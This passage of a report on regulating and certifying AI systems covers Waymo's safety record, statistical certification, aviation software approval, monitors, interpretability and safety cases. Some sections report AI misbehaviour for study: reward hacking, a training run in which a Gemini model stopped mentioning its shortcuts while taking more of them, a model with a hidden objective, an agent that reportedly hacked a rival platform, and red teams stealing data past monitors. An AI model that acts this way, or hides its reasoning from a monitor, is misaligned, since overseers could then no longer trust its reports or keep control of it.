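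At least two fatal crashes followed in 2025. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes one in San Francisco in January as the first involving a truly driverless vehicle. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into an empty Waymo that the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle then hit the rider and drove away.

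Average human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had only two by June 2026, that is encouraging, but average drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With three, the figure would be 15%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

### Is a lower total enough?

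In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen think total harm gets too much attention. They accept that an automated vehicle should cause no more harm than human drivers, but consider this only one of several conditions it should meet.

One proposed condition is that automated vehicles should not shift harm to other people. The researcher Noah Goodall doubted that the public would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 more people would survive. The condition is especially meant to protect children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, as well as present road users who would bear risks for the benefit of future ones. A fleet could reduce the average risk while increasing it for one of these groups.

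Koopman and Widen also object to negligent driving, meaning driving with less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. In one hypothetical case, automated vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way could not use an otherwise excellent record as a defence.

Their objection about software challenges the formula exp(−rn), which assumes that the rate stays constant and that crashes are independent. An update can change the rate overnight, and because every car runs the same software, a bad update or a city-wide power cut can cause many crashes at once. Strictly, each new release starts a new record. Waymo pools its releases because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's record so far, but miles driven on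 earlier releases cannot rule out a fault introduced in the latest one.

Another concern is a "risk subsidy", in which good brakes or other safety equipment hide that the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent-model cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same reductions as in the comparison with all human drivers.

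Waymo's record also shows no sign that harm has shifted to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. It can't show whether the same is true for smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a bus. The rarer a group's injuries are, the more miles it takes to detect a change in them.

In another of Koopman and Widen's invented cases, total deaths halve but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo's cars later showed a pattern of illegally passing stopped school buses, which led to a software recall in December 2025. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't change the crash record, so the company could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers while its cars repeatedly broke a rule that protects children.

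Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, takes the opposing view. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says people should judge driverless vehicles by data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that the public has expected machines to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Some human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and a fair comparison would need to account for how many buses each group encountered. The uniform software that worries Koopman and Widen also lets a company correct a fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

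Both sides can be right because they are mostly answering different questions. A much lower injury rate is a strong reason to let the service continue, and taking the cars off the road because of how they behave around school buses would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But the lower rate doesn't justify leaving the fault in place, since the company can fix it without giving up the benefit. A regulator needs to check conduct around school buses directly, with staged tests and reports of violations, because a crash record would reveal the problem only after a child had been hurt.

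How much safer than a human driver an automated vehicle should be is partly a question of values. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not by itself make a vehicle safe. Koopman and Widen cite a survey suggesting that people might tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver but would want a hundredfold improvement before broadly accepting the risk. Waymo's injury rate is five to six times lower than its human benchmark.

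### Choosing a failure rate in advance

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want authorities to state publicly how much evidence a safety record needs before a system goes on sale. They note that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Perl also worked on *Beyond Benchmarks*, and this proposal is an attempt to improve on approval by benchmark.

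In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which that limit applies, ε. Levy and Perl compare δ to the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and to a speed limit, which implicitly allows some deaths in return for mobility. No measurement can determine the right value, so they would not leave the choice to engineers or developers.

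In the second stage, the developer tests the system against those values without anyone needing to see inside it. For a braking system that recognises pedestrians, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise.
2. Record how much confidence the system gives to its best wrong answer each time.
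3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ. With the bell curve, the tester can estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, which simple counting cannot do. Levy and Perl would also divide the total allowance among different hazards, weighted by how often the car meets them.

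The method's weak point is the arithmetic for very rare failures. The paper proposes the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the braking system and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, for the final margin. Reducing that margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A margin of one percentage point takes only about 23,000 pictures, so the method looks usable for modest requirements but hopeless for the one in the braking example. The paper gives no test results for a real braking system. In small networks where exact calculation was possible, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true probability, which is far too coarse to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

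The certificate also depends on assumptions that may fail. It assumes a bell curve, which often does not fit when a language model is tested with typing errors. The developer can then narrow the certified conditions or try every possible input, but trying every input is impractical for large systems. Random alterations do not represent an attacker looking for the worst input, and a sample can miss a small but dangerous gap.

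If real use drifts outside the sampled conditions, such as when the car encounters weather missing from the pictures, the certified failure rate no longer applies. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects the change and triggers a safe fallback manoeuvre. But recognising unfamiliar conditions is a hard perception problem, and the monitor would need evidence of its own. The developer would also have to repeat the test after every material update.

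Even so, separating the two stages is useful. A published δ would let the public argue about how much risk to accept, and outsiders could repeat the test and prove a certificate wrong.

### Revising standards after each crash

Fodouop's proposal for crash-adaptive regulation would instead have regulators revise their standards after each crash. One crash is almost useless for estimating how often crashes happen, but it can reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to test for, as the early airbag deaths did.

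Taken literally, the proposal would overwhelm a regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so the company added roughly 100 million miles in the next six months. At Waymo's reported injury-crash rate, that mileage implies an injury crash about every three days. In many of these crashes another driver hit the Waymo, so its driving may need no correction. NHTSA took seven years just to propose its change to the brake standard.

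Frequent revision could also fit the rules too closely to the latest crash. A car that brakes earlier for roadside shadows might avoid hitting one pedestrian but cause several rear-end collisions. A more workable approach would be to investigate serious crashes and repeated near misses, fix the particular fault through a recall, and add a new test only when other companies' cars could fail in the same way.

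### Evidence that arrives after approval

A safety record exists only after deployment, so it cannot justify the decision to deploy. According to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite, Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. Average human drivers would have had about 0.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a crash-free record would have been almost no evidence of safety. Testing with a trained operator in the car helps, but it measures the operator and the software together.

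Regulators can limit the risk by starting with small deployments. Suppose a new system had twice the human rate of injury crashes. A regulator would need about 6 million miles of driving to have a good chance of detecting this, and by then the system would have had around 18 injury crashes, nine more than human drivers would have had. Detecting a doubled death rate from deaths alone would take more than 800 million miles and about 18 deaths. This supports the staged approval that London and Danks proposed, with injury crashes and dangerous conduct as the triggers for stopping.

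Such a record can justify renewing or expanding an approval, provided that operators report both crashes and miles driven. The new driving rules include duties to monitor vehicles in service. A record is harder to build for a chatbot because there is no obvious equivalent of a mile. In either case, whoever allows the first release has to rely on tests and on what they can learn about the system's design or how its maker developed it.

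## Can regulators certify what is inside the system?

Aviation authorities must approve an airliner's flight-control software before the plane carries passengers, but no test programme could fly long enough to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The authorities therefore also certify its internal design, by checking what engineers meant the software to do and whether each part of the code serves that purpose. This is much harder with an AI system built around a trained neural network.

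### How aviation certifies ordinary software

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, describes how the certification process begins for a large aeroplane. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and rate how bad it would be to lose each one, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rating helps determine whether the equipment needs a backup and how strict its development must be, from level E to level A, the strictest.

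The main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to derive detailed software requirements from the system requirements and then write the code from those. At the stricter levels, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Reviewers look for unimplemented requirements and for code that no requirement calls for.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false in each. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would fail. If the tests never exercise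 some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

An inspector can use this chain to draw conclusions about untested cases. If no other code can deploy reverse thrust, the program will not deploy it in flight at any altitude, so nobody has to test each one.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic gap" in AI systems, where no specification states which output should follow from which input. ("Homologation" means type approval.) In a network that recognises pedestrians, an engineer cannot trace the requirement "recognise children" to particular trained values, or remove values that serve no requirement.

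Measuring code coverage does not help either. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single test can run all of its code.

Even the requirement is hard to write. Delseny and colleagues start with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" corrects this, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. The training pictures have to supply that definition, so they count the pictures as part of the specification and want them to be correct, complete and representative. If the pictures show few wheelchair users, the specification covers them poorly too. And nobody can prove that a sample of pictures is representative without knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

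Other industries have been cautious for this reason. According to Delseny and colleagues, the European standard for railway software did not recommend AI for anything above the lowest safety level. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adds that the written standards were also a problem, because nobody could yet turn them into formal specifications that software tools could check.

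### Proving that a system has a property

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a given range. For a neural network, a computer can take a range of inputs and calculate the range of values that each unit could have, through to the output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified prototype networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

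Those networks had 300 units each and five inputs, all of them physical quantities such as distance. A camera image supplies millions of inputs, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian ahead". Proofs about image networks therefore usually establish something weaker, for example that slight changes to a given picture will not change the network's answer, which may still be wrong.

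It is often easier to prove something about a simpler component around the network. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of driving rules written as formulas. Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to react, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

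d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and c is the hardest braking by the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres while reacting and 67.6 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 41 metres.

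If the rear car has this gap and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, it cannot hit the car in front. The proof covers every pattern of braking within the stated limits, so nobody needs to test each one. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Gap actually needed | Gap the car would keep |
|---|---|---|
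| None | 41 m | 41 m |
| Worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² | 58 m | 41 m |
| Sensors overstate the front car's speed by 10% | 41 m | 33 m |
| The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 80 m | 41 m |

The speed and distance of the car in front come from the perception system, which usually relies on neural networks. If the networks fail to detect that car, the rule cannot be applied. The proof is still valuable because it removes one source of error and shows exactly what the rest of the system must provide.

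Some of the assumptions are also policy choices. A car that always left 80 metres would be safe even behind a car that stopped dead, but other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Whoever sets the value of c therefore decides which crashes the car must be able to avoid. A regulator could make that choice openly, as Levy and Perl want authorities to do with failure rates.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares formal methods with simulation and road tests. Formal methods can cover every scenario within a model of traffic, and after a software update engineers often need to change only a small part of the proof. However, formal methods are the least realistic of the three, because a detailed model soon becomes too large to analyse.

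### Limits around the network

RSS can also serve as an independent monitor. The network proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate program checks the gap and brakes if it is too short. Delseny and colleagues describe a general version of this design, in which a monitor switches from a neural controller to a simpler one that performs less well but offers high assurance. Engineers can certify the monitor and the simple controller by traditional methods. They need not explain the network's decisions as long as no dangerous command can get past the monitor.

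A stricter approach is to limit what the system can do. A delivery robot whose motor cannot exceed 6 km/h cannot hit anyone at 30 km/h. A software agent that can prepare payments but has no bank password cannot send them. These limits must be outside the model, because the model may fail to follow a written instruction not to send payments. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may get around constraints that hinder its goal, and cites a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

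A monitor works well for following distance because the rule is simple, but perception is much harder to monitor. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers generally use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, so a conventional monitor often can't detect when the network has missed a pedestrian. A second network could check the first, but only if the two rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If the second network misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Different training data, sensors and types of model should help, but Delseny and colleagues consider independence difficult to demonstrate.

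The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor detects a problem. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

### Reading the network's internal workings

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the activity inside it. If its methods were reliable enough, an inspector could find the part of a self-driving car's network that represents a pedestrian and check how it affects the brakes.

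In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach its answers. When adding 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. Asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers could also alter internal features and watch the output change, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

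Another Anthropic experiment that month more closely resembled an inspection. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. This is a good argument for giving inspectors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability itself, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

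Interpretability methods can show that a model contains a particular mechanism. But a safety certificate usually requires assurance that no dangerous mechanism exists, and a search that explains only some of a model's behaviour cannot provide it. For now, interpretability findings are better grounds for refusing or questioning an approval than for granting one.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

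Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An inspector can read it without special tools. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested this kind of inspection on models doing programming tasks, which sometimes engaged in "reward hacking", taking a shortcut that earned a good score without doing the job. A monitoring model that read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored.

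But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Reed and colleagues say it has "no necessary connection with the truth", which is too dismissive given OpenAI's results. Still, the reasoning can become less informative if training rewards it for looking good.

Google reported a case of this when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to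 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the report's main passage on these results.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were later 126, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. An inspector who counted suspicious terms in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

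This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalised model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them.

Written reasoning can therefore support a certificate only if the inspector also knows how the developer trained the model and compares the reasoning with what it did. Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. A regulator that required clean reasoning for approval would give every developer a motive to apply such a penalty.

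Some models may be able to disguise their reasoning without any such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting its design rules to machine learning in stages. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). Developers who cannot trace requirements to code must instead provide "learning assurance", which means controlling and documenting the data, the training and the checks on the trained model.

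In a 2026 summary for other aviation authorities, EASA describes the aim as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The developer must define requirements, test for robustness, monitor performance, track each version, and control how it collects, selects and labels data. Much of this concerns how the developer works more than what is inside the network.

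EASA has begun turning the guidance into rules, as its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set out. A first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026. Both the guidance and the first proposal stop at Level 2, so they do not cover a network that flies an aircraft without a human. A driverless car needs approval for a comparable degree of independence.

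### The case for and against certifying designs

The main advantage of certifying a design is that the conclusions can extend to situations nobody has tested, as with the following-distance rule. An inspector may also learn why a system did something. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The measured speed would be the same, but the first car needs better information, while the second raises the question of whether software may break the law in an emergency.

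A design rule may tie developers to one technique, as the mirror rule did. DO-178C's coverage tests made sense for code that people wrote, but they reveal little about a neural network. Requiring a formal proof for every network would favour small networks, even if larger ones recognised pedestrians better. Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what the developer must demonstrate and leaving the method open, as a safety case does. They would then need staff who can judge unfamiliar methods.

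Secrecy is a smaller problem. Developers do not want to reveal their training data or a model's trained values, and details of its safeguards could help attackers, but inspectors can examine such material in confidence. Locherer and colleagues note that Europe's AI Act gives outside assessors access to the data and the model in some cases. The public must then trust the inspector's conclusion, because outsiders cannot repeat the inspection the way any competent laboratory can repeat a crash test.

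The most serious objection is that engineers may prove the wrong property. Delseny and colleagues describe an attempt by the US Federal Aviation Administration to reduce certification to three general properties. The intended functions must be the right ones, the product must carry them out correctly, and anything else in it must do no unacceptable harm. The Boeing 737 MAX failed on the first. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The code did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented either crash. Someone had to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and whether anyone asks that depends on how the company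 develops its products.

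## Does certifying the development process make products safer?

Under management-based regulation, a company has to manage its own risks, and inspectors check that it does. For example, a regulator can require the company to ask what happens when a sensor fails, even if the regulator does not know which sensors the product has.

### From a list of hazards to an audit

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. Equipment mandates govern operations, performance standards govern results, and management-based rules govern planning.

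Meat inspection shows why a regulator might want to intervene so early. US inspectors used to rely on examining carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). In a plant that cooks chicken, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Identify.** The firm draws a flow chart of its production and lists the hazards at each stage, such as salmonella surviving in undercooked meat.
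2. **Plan.** It picks the points where it can control each hazard, here the oven, and sets a limit, such as 74 °C at the centre of the meat.
3. **Act and check.** Staff cook the meat to that temperature and measure it at set intervals.
4. **Correct.** If a batch falls short, the firm keeps it off the market, finds the cause and prevents a repeat.
5. **Document.** The firm records all of this and reviews whether the plan is working.
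6. **Face an audit.** Inspectors may read the plan and the records, and take their own samples.

The firm does not need advance approval for its plan, but it breaks the law if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

Other rules of this type vary in how much they require. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the US began requiring firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. But the firm does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

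A safety management system makes these steps a permanent part of the organisation. Aviation regulators divide it into four parts: a policy that names the accountable managers, a procedure for assessing risks, checks on whether the controls work, and training that encourages staff to report problems. If a driverless taxi brakes late for a cyclist but does not hit them, then in a working system someone logs the event, a named engineer has to explain it by a set date, and someone else confirms after the software update that the fault is gone. NHTSA itself lacked this discipline when it handled the General Motors airbag failures.

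### Varied firms and results that are hard to measure

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has too little reason to find out or share what it knows. Whether the government should make the firm do the planning depends on how similar the firms are and how cheaply the government can measure the results.

| | Firms are similar and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
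|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Equipment mandate or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Equipment mandate | Management-based regulation |

Pipeline rules show the difference between requiring a specific safeguard and requiring a company to write its own safety programme. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* explains that external corrosion is well understood and that a low electric current through the steel works against it almost everywhere, so US and Canadian regulators require that remedy. The risk that someone will dig into a pipe depends on who lives and works nearby, so the US regulator also requires each operator to write its own programme for preventing such damage.

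Small firms may struggle with this freedom. When the regulator extended a planning rule to local gas networks, it affected hundreds of small utilities. Many complained that they had too few engineers to design a management system, and they preferred to be told what to do. A start-up with ten employees and a powerful AI model might well prefer that too, for the same reason.

Management-based regulation looks most attractive where results are hard to measure, but a regulator will also find it hardest there to tell whether a firm's management is any good. Coglianese and Lazer accept that the benefits are only potential, and that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public's interest seriously.

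### A leash for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue for applying this approach to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). Coglianese is the law professor who disputed that the courts had driven NHTSA from rules to recalls, and Crum is a computer scientist. They write that a guardrail keeps traffic on a path chosen in advance. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects people only while someone holds the other end.

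They argue that AI systems differ too much in purpose, design and training data, and change too quickly, for one set of fixed rules. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 AI risks. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it addresses. If a regulator bans developers from using data on race, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it does.

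Coglianese and Crum would have firms document what a system is for, list how it could fail, test it against deliberate attacks and keep monitoring it after release. Regulators could read the records and the training information, and outside auditors could review the firms' plans. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more damage or had already caused trouble. A film recommender might face none of these requirements, while a developer with a bad record might need the regulator to approve its plan.

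They concede in a footnote that a performance test may still be reasonable when AI performs a narrow, well-defined task inside a larger product, such as an AI-assisted braking system. They also accept specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. So their argument is about the breadth of a system's task. An automated driving system falls somewhere in between, because it has one job and regulators can count its crashes per mile, but nobody can list all the situations it will meet.

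Coglianese and Crum's best example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently classify her or predict her path. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more testing at night.

Findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, strengthen the case for better management. Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. To avoid reacting to false alarms, the software also delayed emergency braking for one second after it recognised a danger. The NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment procedures and safety culture. A competent reviewer should have noticed that the list of hazards left out pedestrians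 away from crossings, even without understanding the neural network.

That review would still not have shown that the finished car was safe. *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (Vincent, 2021) therefore proposes both process and performance standards for driverless cars. Process standards would give the public reason to trust that a car will make the decisions its manufacturer says it will, and performance standards would address whether those decisions keep people safe. The paper also proposes prompt corrective action for whatever still goes wrong. Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, notes that responsible companies already follow industry process standards but that developers can legally ignore them. Intel supported the work and owned Mobileye, whose driving rules were a candidate for the performance standard.

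### Measured effects on pollution and food poisoning

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare changes at those that had to plan with changes at those that did not. Plants under the rules reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut waste at its source.

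Later reviews of the research estimate that the extra reduction was about 30% and lasted around six years. It may have faded because the first plan found all the cheap savings, in which case the rule had achieved its purpose. Or firms may have stopped taking the exercise seriously, which would be more worrying for AI, where new risks keep appearing. The factories also report their own release figures, and states that pass such laws may put pressure on polluters in other ways.

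*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) studied the extension of HACCP to fruit and vegetable juice. It used national records for 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar group that the rule does not cover. It estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

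The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had forecast at least 6,000 fewer illnesses a year, but many cases of food poisoning never reach the national records, so the two figures are not directly comparable. More importantly, the juice rule required more than planning. Processors also had to meet a target of reducing the most dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, usually by pasteurising the juice. The study shows that the rule as a whole worked, but the target may account for much of the improvement.

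Evidence from voluntary programmes is more mixed. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11 to 15%. These programmes mostly offered advice, grants and awards. But they also reviewed earlier research on voluntary schemes such as ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, and found that some studies showed clear benefits while others showed none, sometimes for the same scheme.

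Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties for failing to report changed factories' releases of a chemical only when regulators could easily monitor it. If that holds more widely, a duty to plan will have the least effect where the regulator cannot see the result, which is the situation it is supposed to suit under Coglianese and Lazer's theory.

There is fairly good evidence that mandatory planning can reduce frequent, countable harms by a moderate amount, although Coglianese and Nash (2006) already noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that there are few studies. There is hardly any evidence on whether it reduces rare disasters, because measuring the rate of rare events takes a lot of data. Measuring the death rate from driving, for example, takes hundreds of millions of miles.

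### How to build and attack a safety case

Britain made safety cases central to offshore oil regulation after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator kept separate rules for each piece of equipment, but according to the National Academies, it also wanted to cover dangers that arise when many factors on a platform interact, which those rules can miss.

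A safety case starts with a claim about a particular product in a particular use. The firm breaks the claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. For example, a company that wants to run 35 kg delivery robots on the pavements of one town has to show, among other things, that a collision with a pedestrian would not cause serious injury.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A robot that hits a pedestrian will not seriously injure them. |
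| Argument | The force of a collision depends mainly on weight and speed, and the motor cannot drive the robot faster than 6 km/h. |
| Evidence | Speed measurements on 20 robots, and collisions with a dummy at 6 km/h. |
| Rebuttal | The town has steep streets, and a robot rolling downhill can go faster than its motor drives it. At 12 km/h it would hit with four times the energy. |
| Revision | The company adds a brake that comes on above 6 km/h, tests it on the steepest street in the wet, and bans the robots from steeper ground. |

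The rebuttal identifies a flaw in the argument, since limiting the motor does not limit the whole robot. A reviewer could also challenge the evidence. The dummy recorded the force of the collision, but even a gentle push might make an elderly person fall and break a hip. The company would then need evidence about falls, or a weaker claim. Each such challenge improves the product or narrows its permitted use, as long as the company has not already decided that the robot is safe.

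The standard cautionary example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People had treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying.

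### Safety cases for advanced AI models

Researchers have been adapting the method to advanced AI since 2024. In March of that year, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If neither argument holds, the developer could argue that the model is trustworthy despite its dangerous abilities, or rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

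Britain's AI Security Institute helped to develop a template for the inability argument in November 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists the ways a criminal could use the model, sets tasks that stand in for steps of a real attack, and argues that a model failing them would be little help to a criminal. A reviewer can object that the testers gave the model poorer tools than a criminal would have, or that the model did badly on purpose. Once a model can do the tasks, the developer needs a different argument.

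A sketch from January 2025, by researchers at the institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, deals with controls. Its example is a company that uses an AI agent internally and worries that the agent might steal data. A red team of testers makes a model try to steal data past the company's monitors, and the company measures how often the attempt succeeds. If the testers' attacks are at least as good as anything the real agent would try, that rate is an upper limit on the risk. The limit depends on this assumption, which becomes harder to defend as models become more capable than their testers.

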